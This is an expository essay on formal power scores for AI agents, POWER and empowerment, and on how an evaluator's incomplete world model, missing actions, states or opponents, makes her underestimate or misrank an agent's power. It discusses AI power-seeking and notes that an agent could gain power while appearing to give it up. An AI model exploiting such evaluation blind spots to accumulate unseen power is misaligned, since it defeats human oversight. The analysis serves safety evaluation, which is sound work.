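# Formal power scores and the options an evaluator does not know about

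## Power scores and the world models behind them

A formal power score measures how well an agent (a person or a machine) could achieve many different goals from its present situation. Researchers compute it in a model of the agent's surroundings, which lists the situations that can arise, the actions open to the agent, and what each action leads to. Suppose an evaluator computes this score for a robot in a room, using a model that includes only the three doors she found as exits. The robot knows of a fourth exit, a hatch behind a ceiling panel. Even if her arithmetic is correct, her score leaves out the hatch, so it does not measure the robot's power in the actual room.

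The wish for a low score comes from research on the safety of artificial intelligence. Nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI system reliably share its designers' purposes. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, starts from that admission and asks whether designers could still build capable agents that have limited impact and do not seek power. His theorems supply the motive: in a broad class of environments, most of the goals one could write down for an agent are best served by avoiding deactivation. A score that averages over many goals would let an evaluator set aside the question of what the system wants. If it could achieve little whatever it wanted, its wanting the wrong thing would matter less. (An average can hide a few goals at which the agent would do very well, so even a correct low score falls short of a guarantee.)

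*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives a second reason to measure power. Evaluators need a measure to recognise an AI that is amassing power, and also to track how much power people keep as they hand more of their affairs to machines. An evaluator becomes dangerously overconfident when her model omits one of the AI's options, or when she credits people with options they do not have.

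The example involves three descriptions of the room. The *true environment* consists of the states, actions and effects that exist, whether or not anyone knows about them. The *evaluator's model* is the description she uses to compute the score. The *agent's model* is the robot's own representation of its actions and their effects. An *option* is a course of action together with the outcome it leads to, so going through the hatch and reaching the place beyond it is one option.

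### POWER

Most of this work uses the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability for every state that might come next. These transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on the path that led there, which is what "Markov" means. A reward function assigns a number to each state and represents a goal. For example, a function that gives 1 to the garden and 0 to everywhere else represents the goal of being in the garden. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. The optimal value V*(s) is the largest expected total discounted reward that any policy can collect starting from state s.

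Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, build their measure on a philosophical account of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. V*(s) captures the ability to achieve one goal. They average it over many, with two corrections:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

E is the average over reward functions R, drawn from a distribution that the evaluator chooses. The distribution needs to cover a range of goals. If it put all its weight on a single reward function that gave a high reward only at one dead end, that dead end would be rated the most powerful state. R(s) is subtracted because the agent collects that reward for being in its current state, which it cannot control. Rewards from the next step onward have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), and that sum grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by (1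 − γ)/γ turns the total into a weighted average of future rewards, so if every reward lies between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

Suppose the robot must leave the room, each exit leads to a different place where it then stays, and each place's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. For any one goal, the robot's best plan is to go to the place with the highest reward, and the discount factors cancel. With three exits, POWER is therefore the expected maximum of three draws, which is 3/4. With n exits it is n/(n + 1), so the hatch, as a fourth exit, raises it to 4/5.

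A robot with only one exit has no choice, yet it scores 1/2 rather than 0. Turner and colleagues get the same score for a state that the agent can never leave. A score is therefore low only relative to other states under the same distribution of goals, and a figure such as 0.6 means little unless the distribution is stated. POWER also depends on how often the agent can occupy the states it can reach, not only on how many there are. In one of their examples, an agent can stay where it is or step to a neighbouring state that always sends it back. If it could remain in either state, it would score 2/3 at every discount rate. Because it can occupy the neighbouring state only every other step, its score falls from 2/3 towards 7/12 as the discount rate γ rises to 1.

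### Empowerment

An older measure does without goals altogether. Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment in 2005, and Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, survey the work that followed. The idea is to treat the agent's actions as the input of a communication channel and its later observations as the output, and to ask how much information the agent could send to its own future sensors. For actions A and later observations S,

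empowerment = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

H(S) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the later observation before one knows the action, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows it. The maximum, which information theorists call the channel capacity, is over all probability distributions on the actions.

In a deterministic world each action has one outcome, so H(S|A) is zero. The agent does best by spreading its choices evenly over the outcomes, and its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct observed states it can reach. Three exits give log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, and four give 2 bits. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions that all do the same thing, whose empowerment is zero. If one of those actions led somewhere else, empowerment would rise to one bit. An agent that chose evenly among its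 actions would transmit only about 0.08 of a bit, which is why the definition takes a maximum. An evaluator who left out that one action would still report zero.

POWER and empowerment can give very different results for the same situation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case in which an assistant robot can either let a person flip seven switches freely while blocking all four of the person's goals, or freeze the switches and allow the goals. Over three steps, the first option gives the person 9 bits of empowerment but access to none of the goals, while the second gives about 3.7 bits and access to all of them. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead. They present a small environment where the answer depends on whether that number is odd or even and does not converge as the number grows.

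The two measures share a weakness here, because estimates of both depend on a world model that may be wrong. Salge and colleagues warn that an agent's estimate of its own empowerment "can be skewed by the quality of the agent world model", whereas its actual empowerment depends on its body and the world it is in. An outside evaluator also relies on a model, which can be wrong in different places from the agent's.

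### What the agent could do, and what it can find

Suppose now that the room has a fifth exit, a loose grating under a cabinet, which neither the evaluator nor the robot has noticed. Three different numbers then have some claim to be the robot's power:

1. *Modelled POWER*, the optimal score in the evaluator's model. She has three exits, so it is 3/4.
2. *True POWER*, the optimal score in the true environment. There are five exits, so it is 5/6.
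3. *Knowledge-relative power*, the average success over the same goals in the true environment, counting only the policies that the robot can actually find. It knows of four exits, so it is 4/5.

(To speak of the true score assumes that the environment has one right division into states, which is open to dispute.)

Turner and colleagues already define knowledge-relative power. They observe that some policy has the reader choosing a winning lottery ticket, though nobody would say the reader has the power to win the lottery. They replace the optimal policy with a function that takes a goal and returns, informally, "the best policy which the agent knows about". In their example, an agent has 10^(10^10) actions and can end up in five places, two of which it can reach only by one particular action each. An agent learning by trial will soon find the other three places but in practice will never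 find these two. With rewards drawn as in the room and γ at its limit of 1, the agent's power is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it can reach three places, and 5/6 if it ever learns to reach all five.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between potential empowerment, the most control an agent could have from a state, and effective empowerment, the control that a particular set of learned behaviours achieves. Potential empowerment is the maximum of effective empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a measure of individual power from Heitzig and Potham that is likewise based on how likely a person would be to attain each goal, given a model of how that person behaves. The measure does not assume that the person behaves optimally. They add that the results hold for the actual person only so far as the model is accurate.

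Knowledge-relative power never exceeds true POWER, provided both are computed with the same goals and discount rate. For any single goal, V* is the maximum value over all policies, including the one the agent finds, so the agent cannot do better than V*. Averaging over goals preserves this order. The inequality holds even when the agent's beliefs are false, because they affect only which policy it chooses.

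Modelled POWER can be lower or higher than true POWER. If the evaluator's model omits some actions but otherwise matches the true environment, modelled POWER cannot exceed true POWER, because she has maximised over fewer policies. The difference is the *shortfall*. But a model can also include options that don't exist. If only two of the three doors existed and the evaluator had mistaken a mural for the third, true POWER would be 2/3 and her score of 3/4 would be too high.

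Her score can also overstate or understate what the robot can do. A robot that had found only one door would have a knowledge-relative power of 1/2, below her score of 3/4, while the robot that knows about the hatch has 4/5. An evaluator who tests her model against weak agents will therefore find that it overstates what they manage, and may come to treat its score as a cautious upper limit, though it is one only for agents that know of no options outside the model.

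### Four ways for the model to be wrong

First, the evaluator may have left out an *action*. Every state in her model is real and every listed action does what she thinks, but the robot can also do something she hasn't listed. This omission can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, as it would if the hatch opened onto the same corridor as the first door. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, point out that such omissions are natural. In the standard theory, the decision maker knows all the states and actions. But in a video game, the potential actions might include every combination of mouse movements, key presses and eye movements in front of a webcam, and a first-time player may consider only the arrow keys. Humanoid robots often have more than 20 degrees of freedom. Their designers can program a few basic actions by hand, such as walking on level ground, but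 cannot write out the useful sequences of movement for every terrain.

The problem is different when the model is missing a *state*, such as the roof that the hatch leads to. Halpern and colleagues do not think missing states cause a decision maker much trouble so long as she knows her actions, since she can take a known action, arrive somewhere new, and add that state to her model. An evaluator who computes a score without acting can't discover states this way. The omission also affects the goals she samples, because reward functions assign numbers to states, and none of her thousands of sampled goals will assign one to the roof. If she drops the roof together with every action that leads there, her score can only fall or stay the same, with rewards drawn as above. If she instead keeps the action and sends it to some other state, her score may be too high or too low.

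The evaluator may also have *merged* states that differ. Salge and colleagues give an inequality for one version of this: average empowerment computed with full knowledge of the world's state is at least as large as the average computed with partial knowledge, which is at least as large as the value computed with none. For example, suppose a panel has two buttons and a concealed switch that, half the time, swaps what the buttons do. Someone who knows the switch's position has one bit of control. If the evaluator pools the two positions, each button leads to each result half the time, so she computes zero bits. Merging can also raise a score. If she uses a single state, "at the gate", for a robot with the key and a robot without it, and lets the gate open from that state, she credits the keyless robot with access to everything beyond the gate. Merging can lower the score when she averages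 over the merged states, and can raise it when she allows from the merged state whatever any one of them allows.

The last error is a wrong *transition probability*. The evaluator knows of the third door and the garden behind it, but misjudges how often the passage leads there. Suppose the passage otherwise leads the robot to the corridor behind the first door. As the probability of reaching the garden rises from 0 to 1, the score of a three-door room rises from 2/3 to 3/4, so an evaluator who underestimates that probability will also score the room too low, and vice versa. Existing methods handle this error best. Halpern and colleagues describe a learning algorithm, RMAX, that tries each known action enough times to estimate its effects. It comes close to optimal play in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions, but it must be given the list of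 actions at the start.

### Uncertainty and unawareness

At the extreme, a wrong probability and a missing action produce the same score. An evaluator might know about the hatch but be certain that the duct behind it comes down in the corridor outside the first door, when in fact it goes to the roof. Her score is 3/4, the same as that of her colleague who never looked at the ceiling. If she can be persuaded that there is one chance in ten that the duct leads to the roof and that the robot knows it, she can compute the score both ways and take the weighted average, 0.9 × 3/4 + 0.1 × 4/5 = 0.755. Her colleague cannot make this correction, because someone who does not know about the hatch has no possibility to assign a probability to.

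Decision theorists call the second condition unawareness, which means having no representation of a possibility at all, as opposed to giving it a low probability. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, describes it as a "lack of conception rather than the lack of information". In a separate paper, Schipper proposes a test based only on a person's preferences. An event is null for someone if what would happen in it never affects her choices. For an evaluator who gives "the duct leads to the roof" probability zero, that event is null but its negation is not, since her choices depend entirely on what would happen if the duct did not lead to the roof. For an evaluator who has never thought of the duct, both are null. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) turns the same idea into an axiom, which states that a person is aware of an event exactly when she is aware of its negation.

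Researchers disagree about whether an ordinary list of states can represent unawareness at all. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini claim to have shown that it cannot. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (2016) argues that their proof needs certain assumptions about unawareness to hold at every state, and that the result does not follow if the assumptions hold only at some "real" states. The paper concedes that a further assumption would restore the impossibility result, but suggests that two important notions of awareness do not satisfy it. Even if the reply succeeds, it helps a theorist who can see all the states and wants to describe what someone else is unaware of, while the evaluator would have to describe her own unawareness.

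An evaluator may know that there are options she is unaware of. Halpern and colleagues model a decision maker in this position by giving her an extra action, called *explore*, which sometimes reveals a new one. A decision maker who doesn't realise that she is unaware of any actions has no use for *explore* and keeps choosing from the list she has. The device is meant for someone who can act and wait to see what turns up. The formula for POWER takes only states, actions and probabilities as inputs, so it has no term for a suspicion that the list is incomplete. Even if the evaluator strongly suspects that the room has another way out, her score stays at 3/4 until she adds an exit and its destination to the model.

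## How much a missing option lowers the score

The evaluator who overlooks the hatch scores the robot at 3/4 instead of 4/5, which is only 0.05 too low. The size of such an error depends on how many options she has found, how many she has missed, and which goals she averages over. The formulas and worked examples below are original unless attributed to a named work.

### The basic case

Suppose the agent can reach k outcomes in one step and can stay in whichever it picks, with rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, as before. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER never exceeds the expected value of the highest reward in the environment, and that it equals that value when the agent can move to any state in one step and stay there. In the room, which the robot has to leave, the same reasoning applies to the k outcomes alone. The chance that one draw falls at or below x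 is x, so the chance that all k of them do is x^k. The expected maximum is the area above that curve:

POWER = ∫₀¹ (1 − x^k) dx = 1 − 1/(k + 1) = k/(k + 1)

If the evaluator has missed m further outcomes of the same kind, true POWER is (k + m)/(k + m + 1). Subtracting her score gives

shortfall = m / ((k + 1)(k + m + 1))

As m grows, the shortfall approaches but never exceeds 1/(k + 1), the difference between her score and the maximum score of 1. In a deterministic world, by contrast, the shortfall in empowerment is log₂(k + m) − log₂ k = log₂(1 + m/k), which grows without limit as m grows.

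| Known outcomes | Missing outcomes | Modelled POWER | True POWER | Modelled empowerment (bits) | True empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.58 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 3.17 | 3.32 |
| 9 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 3.17 | 6.63 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.9900 | 0.9901 | 6.63 | 6.64 |

The more outcomes the evaluator knows, the less a missing one lowers POWER. A single omission lowers the score by 0.05 when she knows three outcomes, about 0.009 when she knows nine and 0.0001 when she knows 99. If k is the number of outcomes she knows, the loss falls roughly as 1/k² for POWER and roughly as 1/k for empowerment. When she knows nine outcomes and has missed another 90, including the missing ones raises POWER from 0.90 to 0.99 and more than doubles empowerment.

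The scores are compressed partly because POWER counts luck along with control. Oberman (2026) objects in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* that a state with high rewards whatever the agent does will have high POWER, even though the agent controls nothing. A robot with a single exit already scores 1/2, so more exits can only raise its score within the upper half of the scale, and the first few cover most of that range.

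The ceiling of 1/(k + 1) also depends on the missing outcomes resembling the known ones. Suppose the roof beyond the hatch holds a radio mast, and the roof's reward is drawn uniformly from 0 to 10, while rewards at the three known places still range from 0 to 1. The best reward the robot can get then averages about 5.03, against 0.75 in the evaluator's model. An evaluator who doesn't know the roof exists cannot choose the right range for its reward.

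Some missing options are only shortcuts to places the evaluator has already listed. Turner and colleagues show that as the discount rate γ approaches 1, POWER comes to depend only on the states where the agent can settle or cycle, and not on how it gets there. An evaluator who overlooks such a shortcut may therefore score the agent too low at smaller values of γ, but her error vanishes in the limit. Including the shortcut can sharply raise empowerment over a fixed number of steps if it brings a distant place within reach in that time.

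### What the average conceals

Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 on the roof and 0 everywhere else. The goal's value on POWER's scale is 0 in the evaluator's model, where the robot cannot achieve it, and 1 in the true environment. This difference barely affects the average because uniform draws rarely produce a goal like this. The chance that all three known places get rewards below 0.1 while the roof gets one above 0.9 is one in 10,000.

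Milder cases are common, though. If the evaluator knows 9 outcomes and is missing 90, then for 90 of every 99 goals the best outcome is one she doesn't know about. Her score stays close to the truth because the best of the nine known outcomes is usually a good substitute. On those 90 goals, the robot would lose about 0.1 on average if it were limited to the outcomes she knows.

Some goals can be achieved in only one way. Suppose there are 100 places outside the room, and each goal rewards the robot for being in one of them and nowhere else. If every place is equally likely to be the target, POWER is the share of places that the robot can reach. An evaluator who thinks the robot can reach 9 places, when it can reach 99, reports 0.09 instead of 0.99. With uniform rewards, the same mistake lowered her score from 0.99 to 0.90. If her list of states also omits the 90 places she wrongly thinks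 the robot can't reach, she samples goals about only the ten places she knows. She thinks the robot can reach nine of those, so her score rises to 0.9.

Small shortfalls can also reverse a ranking, which matters because Turner and colleagues define power-seeking by comparison. In their definition, one action is more power-seeking than another if the states it leads to have higher POWER on average. Suppose the robot can enter a left corridor, where the evaluator counts two exits, or a right one, where she counts three. She scores them 2/3 and 3/4 and concludes that turning right is the power-seeking move. If she has missed five exits on the left, the left corridor's true score is 7/8, and the robot could gain power by turning left while appearing to give it up. Missing two exits would be enough to reverse the ranking, since 4/5 is more than 3/4. Two would also be enough if she had counted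 99 exits on the left and 100 on the right.

The evaluator can still rank the corridors wrongly if she relies on a theorem about rankings, because the theorem takes her model as given. Turner and colleagues consider any distribution over goals and every way of shuffling which states get which rewards. They prove that a state with more options has higher POWER than a state with fewer in at least as many of the shuffled versions as it has lower POWER. The theorem favours the right-hand corridor when applied to the evaluator's model, but the left-hand corridor when applied to the true environment.

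The error also spreads beyond the state where the option is missing. Turner and colleagues show that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an agent can step back and forth between two states, the POWER of those states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99. An exit missing from one room therefore affects the scores of neighbouring rooms almost as much as that room's score.

### When the score is a lower bound

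An evaluator whose only mistake is leaving out actions cannot score the agent too high, because she maximises over fewer policies. The same is true of any model in which every policy has a counterpart in the true environment that produces the same sequences of states with the same probabilities. For any goal, the counterpart of the model's best policy yields just as much reward in the true environment, so V*_true(s) ≥ V*_model(s). Averaging over the same goals preserves this inequality, so modelled POWER ≤ true POWER.

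The same holds for empowerment. An agent with extra actions can always give them probability zero, so its maximum over action distributions is at least as high as it would be without them. The two scores are equal if the extra actions never do better than the listed ones.

The condition fails if the evaluator includes an option that does not exist. If one of the three doors is really a mural, the policy of leaving by it has no counterpart in the true environment. A missing option and a fictitious one can cancel out in the score. Suppose the robot has two real doors and a roof hatch, and the evaluator lists three doors, one of them painted. She has the right number of exits, so she gets the correct score of 3/4, but she is still wrong about the goals that involve the roof or the place she imagines behind the mural.

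The score can also be too high if the model ignores an opponent, even when every listed action is real. Suppose a guard knows the robot's goal and can lock one door. He locks the one to the best place, so the robot gets the second best of three, which is worth 1/2 on average. Now add the hatch, which the guard doesn't know about. For a quarter of goals, the roof is the best of the four places, and the robot gets 4/5 on average. For the rest, it gets the second best, worth 3/5 on average, so the overall average is 0.65. An evaluator who has missed both the guard and the hatch reports 0.75.

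If she knows about the guard but not the hatch, she reports 0.5, which is 0.15 too low. That shortfall is three times what it was in the unguarded room. A hidden option is worth more to an agent whose opponents can block the visible ones, so a calculation that assumes no one will interfere may understate how much an omission lowers the score.

Oberman includes opposition in the definition of power. In this setting, a person takes advice from an AI system that can act only by sending messages. For each utility function (a rule that assigns a number to each state and action), the person's power is the value they can guarantee whatever the system sends. Oberman computes it as a game in which the person chooses a policy to maximize the value and the system chooses messages to minimize it. An evaluator who scored an AI system this way, with people as the opposition, would also need a complete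 list of the people's moves. Leaving out one of the system's own actions can only lower the guaranteed value. Crediting people with a countermeasure they do not have would lower it further, but leaving out one they do have could raise it.

### Comparing whole sets of options

The proof above works one goal at a time and averages only at the end, so it applies to more than POWER. Oberman supplies a general form, using what mathematicians call an occupancy measure. For a given policy it records how much of the agent's discounted time goes to each state and action:

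f(x, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γ^t · P(the agent is in state x and takes action a at step t)

These shares add up to 1. A robot that leaves at once and stays in the garden spends a share 1 − γ in the room and γ in the garden. A policy's value for any utility function is the average utility weighted by these shares, divided by 1 − γ. The set of all achievable occupancy measures therefore contains everything that matters for discounted goals of this kind. If we look only at where the robot ends up, three exits give a triangle, with a corner for each place and the randomised policies in between. The hatch adds a fourth corner, which turns the triangle into a tetrahedron with the old triangle as one face.

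In Oberman's ordering, one situation is at least as powerful as another if its set contains the other's set. This is equivalent to having at least as high an optimal value for every utility function. If the first set contains the second, its maximum cannot be lower. Conversely, suppose the first set lacks some point of the second. The first set is convex and closed, so a flat boundary can separate it from that point, and the direction across the boundary toward the point gives a utility function for which the second situation is better. So if a missing option adds any point to the set, the evaluator's value is too low for at least one utility function.

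A score that respects this ordering may give such a pair a tie, but it cannot rank them the wrong way round. Oberman counts both POWER and empowerment as scores of this kind, so an evaluator who has left out an option cannot avoid the problem by switching from one to the other.

But the ordering is only partial. If the evaluator has included the mural and left out the hatch, neither set contains the other, and whether she has scored the robot too high or too low depends on the goals. Tarsney (2025) in effect asks whether a better measure could rank the sets that this ordering leaves unranked, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He works with decision trees that end in a finite number of outcomes. A lottery is a probability distribution over those outcomes. In the simplest sense, one agent has more power than another if it can choose from all the lotteries available to the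 other and some more.

Tarsney wants a ranking that predicts behaviour, so that an agent with randomly generated goals is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked situation. "Randomly generated" here means that the distribution over goals treats all outcomes alike, rules out no range of goals in advance, and gives probability zero to complete indifference. He proves that no ranking of all situations can do this. His proof compares two kinds of control, which are easiest to see with three outcomes:

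- In one situation, the agent can strike out any one outcome, and each of the other two then has probability 1/2.
- In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others.

An agent that is easy to please, with one outcome worth 0 and the others worth 1, gets 1 from striking out the bad outcome but only 4/5 from raising the probability of a good one. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and the others worth 0, gets 1/2 from striking out a bad outcome and 3/5 from raising the probability of the good one. A random agent will therefore almost certainly prefer striking out an outcome if nearly all goals are of the first type, and raising an outcome's probability if nearly all are of the second. Both distributions of goals are compatible with Tarsney's three assumptions, so no single ranking of the two kinds of control can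 fit both.

With uniform rewards, POWER is 0.625 for striking out an outcome and 0.600 for raising one, but other reward distributions reverse that order. So if one evaluator has overlooked the ability to strike out an outcome and another has overlooked the ability to raise one, the environment alone does not determine which of them has made the larger mistake.

Some omissions matter whatever the agent's goal. Tarsney proves that if one set of lotteries lies in the interior of another, every agent that is not indifferent among all outcomes does strictly better with the larger set. He suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy or computing power might enlarge an agent's set in this way. Suppose the exits are unreliable, and the robot reaches the place it chooses 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. Its POWER is then 0.675 and its empowerment is 0.66 bits.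 If the evaluator has missed a tool that makes every choice succeed, the true values are 0.75 and 1.58 bits. Missing the tool lowers the POWER score by 0.075, compared with 0.05 for missing the hatch, even though the tool opens no new place.

Tarsney's extreme case is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser could prefer any other situation to it, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. So an evaluator who has missed an option of that size can't take reassurance from the gaps in the ordering. Yet the omission may barely change her score. A robot that can reach 99 of 100 places has close to absolute power over where it ends up, but with uniform rewards, she could miss 90 of those places and her score would be only 0.09 too low.

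### Small errors and missing effects

A standard result in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, relates errors in a model to errors in value. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, call it the simulation lemma. The lemma compares two MDPs over the same states, whose rewards and transition probabilities differ by at most α. If α is small enough, every policy in the discounted case earns nearly the same expected return in both. To keep the error below ε over T steps with N states, α must be on the order of (ε/(N·T·G))², where G is the largest possible return over T steps.

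Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the form that is now usual. Let κ be the largest share of next-step probability that the model puts in the wrong place, for any state and policy. If the model has the rewards right and they lie between 0 and 1, then

|V_true − V_model| ≤ γκ/(1 − γ)²

Because of the squared term, small errors in the model can have large effects. Oberman works through a close variant of this bound at γ = 0.9, where an agent can collect at most 10. A model that misplaces 5% of the probability at each step may then be wrong by as much as 5.

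Lobel and Parr show that the usual form is too pessimistic. It allows the model to misplace a fresh share κ at every step, until it has misplaced more than all the probability there is. They track instead how far the true and modelled distributions over states still overlap, which after t steps is at least (1 − κ)^t. This gives

|V_true − V_model| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − κ))

They also construct a case that meets this bound exactly, which shows that the bound cannot be improved. In that case, an agent can stay forever in a state with reward 1, but the model includes a probability κ at each step of slipping into a state with reward 0 that the agent cannot leave. With γ = 0.9 and κ = 0.05, the true value is 10 and the modelled value is about 6.9.

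Because the bound holds for every policy, it also holds for the difference between the two optimal values. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns it into a bound on POWER:

|true POWER − modelled POWER| ≤ κ/(1 − γ(1 − κ))

At γ = 0.9, an evaluator's score is within about 0.09 of the true score if they misplace at most 1% of the probability, and within about 0.34 if they misplace at most 5%. If κ is 1, the bound is 1 at every discount rate, which is uninformative because POWER always lies between 0 and 1.

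An evaluator has κ = 1 if she is completely wrong about the effect of a single action in a single state. If she believes that the duct behind the hatch leads to the corridor, but it leads to the roof, the true and modelled distributions do not overlap. Since κ is the largest error anywhere, getting everything else right does not reduce it. The actual shortfall in the room is 0.05, but the bound allows any error up to 1. A cleverer proof from the same assumptions will not tighten the bound. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) draws this conclusion from Lobel and Parr's result and looks instead for improvements in how researchers train the model.

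The lemma does not apply if the action is missing from the model, because the two MDPs must have the same states, actions and discount rate (*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, 2026). An evaluator could add a placeholder action, but she would first have to suspect that one was missing. If she then guessed its effect completely wrong, κ would again be 1.

A version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) replaces the largest error with an average, weighted by how often a policy meets each error in the model. The resulting bound is useful for policies that never go near the duct, but it doesn't help with a policy that enters the duct at the first step, because everything afterwards may differ from what the model predicts.

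Kearns and Singh's learning algorithm treats a state as known only after it has tried every action there many times. They then define a smaller model in which any transition out of the known states leads to a single extra state, where the agent stays for ever and earns nothing. Since true rewards are never negative, a policy's value in this model is a lower bound on its value in the true environment, even though the model misdescribes what lies outside the known states.

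They also prove that, for any goal and any α, either some policy in the cut-down model comes within α of the best true return over T steps, or some policy leaves the known states within T steps with probability greater than α/G. If the return is an average of rewards between 0 and 1, G is at most 1. A shortfall of more than 0.2 on a goal then implies that the agent has a policy that leaves the known states more than a fifth of the time. An evaluator with a full list of actions could look for such a policy by computing the one most likely to leave. But the evaluator in this example has a list that omits the hatch. If all three doors lead to places she knows well, she will calculate that the robot has no chance of leaving the known states, even though it can reach the roof at any time.

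## The view that the score is an objective fact about the agent and its environment

Turner holds that an agent's design and the workings of its environment determine its states, actions and transition probabilities, so its POWER is a fact once someone specifies a distribution over goals. An evaluator who has missed the hatch scores the robot at 3/4, while a colleague who has found it reports 4/5. On Turner's view, the first evaluator is wrong. Some critics of the power-seeking theorems would say that the two have only chosen different models, and that neither number is more correct.

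### How an agent's design fixes its decision process

Turner once shared the critics' view. His argument against it starts from how engineers build a learning agent. They choose a state encoding, which determines what the agent receives, such as camera images or the current screen of a video game. They also choose an action encoding, which determines what the agent can send out, such as a number from 1 to 10 that goes to a motor. These encodings form an interface between the agent and the world. If what the agent receives at each step is a state in the Markov sense, the encodings determine the states and actions and the world determines the transition probabilities, so the evaluator has nothing left to choose.

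His main example is the video game Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze and dies on touching a ghost. He ignores the game's usual points, lets the goal vary, and considers a moment when moving left leads into a red ghost and moving right keeps the game going. Death leads to a single "game over" screen that never changes, while survival keeps many other situations within reach. So for most goals, an agent that cares about the distant future does best to stay alive. If there were 1,000 other situations to settle in, with rewards drawn independently from the same distribution, "game over" would be the best outcome for only one goal in 1,001.

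Anyone who knows the agent's encoding can check how many end states "game over" represents. A critic could say that it represents five googolplex different end states that look alike (a googolplex is 10 to the power of 10^100), but that claim is false. Turner accepts that if it were true, optimal players would tend to die at once, because one of the end states after the ghost catches them would best serve almost every goal.

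The critic has to misdescribe the joystick as well as the screen. Even if the endings did look different, the claim would fail because the player would also need a way to choose among them. In a deterministic game, a player with a four-direction joystick can move from one screen to at most four others. If chance picked the ending instead, moving left would be worth only the average of the endings, however many there were.

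Another critic accepts the argument but says the subjectivity lies in the choice of interface. Someone could describe Pac-Man with only three states: the start, the ghost and "live happily ever after". Each move would then lead to one end state, and staying alive would bring no more power than dying. Turner replies that the engineers make this choice when they build the agent, and that an evaluator can find out what they chose. He doesn't claim that every task has one correct encoding. An agent that received only those three signals would have a different decision process and a different score. An evaluator who is unsure of the design can assign probabilities to several designs and calculate the score for each. She can do this without running the agent, which might be dangerous, but she needs to know how its environment behaves.

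On this account, the score is objective relative to an interface, such as the robot's camera. Suppose two of the robot's three doors lead to a garden and a courtyard that look identical through the camera. If the robot's states are camera images, it can reach only two different end states, and its POWER is 2/3. A better camera would raise that to 3/4, even though the doors and where they lead stay the same. Both scores are correct, but an evaluator worried about something in the courtyard learns little from the score of 2/3.

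### The unread blog

A harder objection concerns a person who records every action in a blog that no one reads. If the evaluator includes the blog in the state, two different histories never lead to the same state, because their blog entries differ. The graph of states becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, all the states then have the same POWER.

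For example, suppose the robot can issue three commands, which take it through the three doors when it is working and do nothing when it is switched off. As γ approaches 1, its POWER approaches 3/4 when it is working and 1/2 when it is off. Now add a record that has room for four commands, affects nothing, and keeps filling even when the robot is off. The robot can then produce 3⁴ = 81 different final records, each of which counts as a separate end state, so its POWER approaches 81/82, or about 0.99, whether it is working or not.

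Turner objects that such a record would be supernatural, since it goes on logging the agent's choices after the agent has been destroyed, which a security camera couldn't do. If the record stopped when the robot was switched off, the disabled robot's score would fall back to 1/2. But his critic can change the example to a robot shut in a small box, which might go on making choices that leave traces inside the box, though it could affect nothing else. And if the world is deterministic and its past can be worked out from its present, the full physical state already contains a record of the robot's actions, except where two actions have exactly the same effect. A model that tracked every atom might therefore have the structure of the tree.

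Turner's better reply is that the scores changed because the new description came with new goals, not because it changed what the robot can bring about. In the unrolled model, a uniform draw gives each record its own reward, so the sampled goals are mostly about what the record contains. If the evaluator instead carries over her original goals, a place has the same reward whatever the record contains. Since the record influences nothing, every plan takes the robot through the same places as before and earns the same reward. POWER then returns to 3/4 for the working robot and 1/2 for the disabled one.

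Someone still has to decide which differences between states the goals may depend on, because the encodings and the dynamics don't determine that. Turner points out that the goals people might give an agent are much more structured than random preferences over action records. His critic suggests giving simpler goals more weight. POWER can be computed with either distribution, so the two can state their assumptions and check each other's calculations. An evaluator who leaves out the hatch, however, is wrong about where the robot can go, whereas leaving out the blog only ignores a distinction that may not matter to her.

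### Effects that the encoding does not list

Turner mentions that the computer running Pac-Man might suffer a hardware failure or be hit by a gamma ray, but he does not think such events are worth modelling over the periods for which people train agents. This is reasonable for random accidents. If a failure has a one-in-a-billion chance of ending the game at each step, leaving it out changes POWER by at most about one ten-millionth when γ = 0.99, according to Lobel and Parr's bound.

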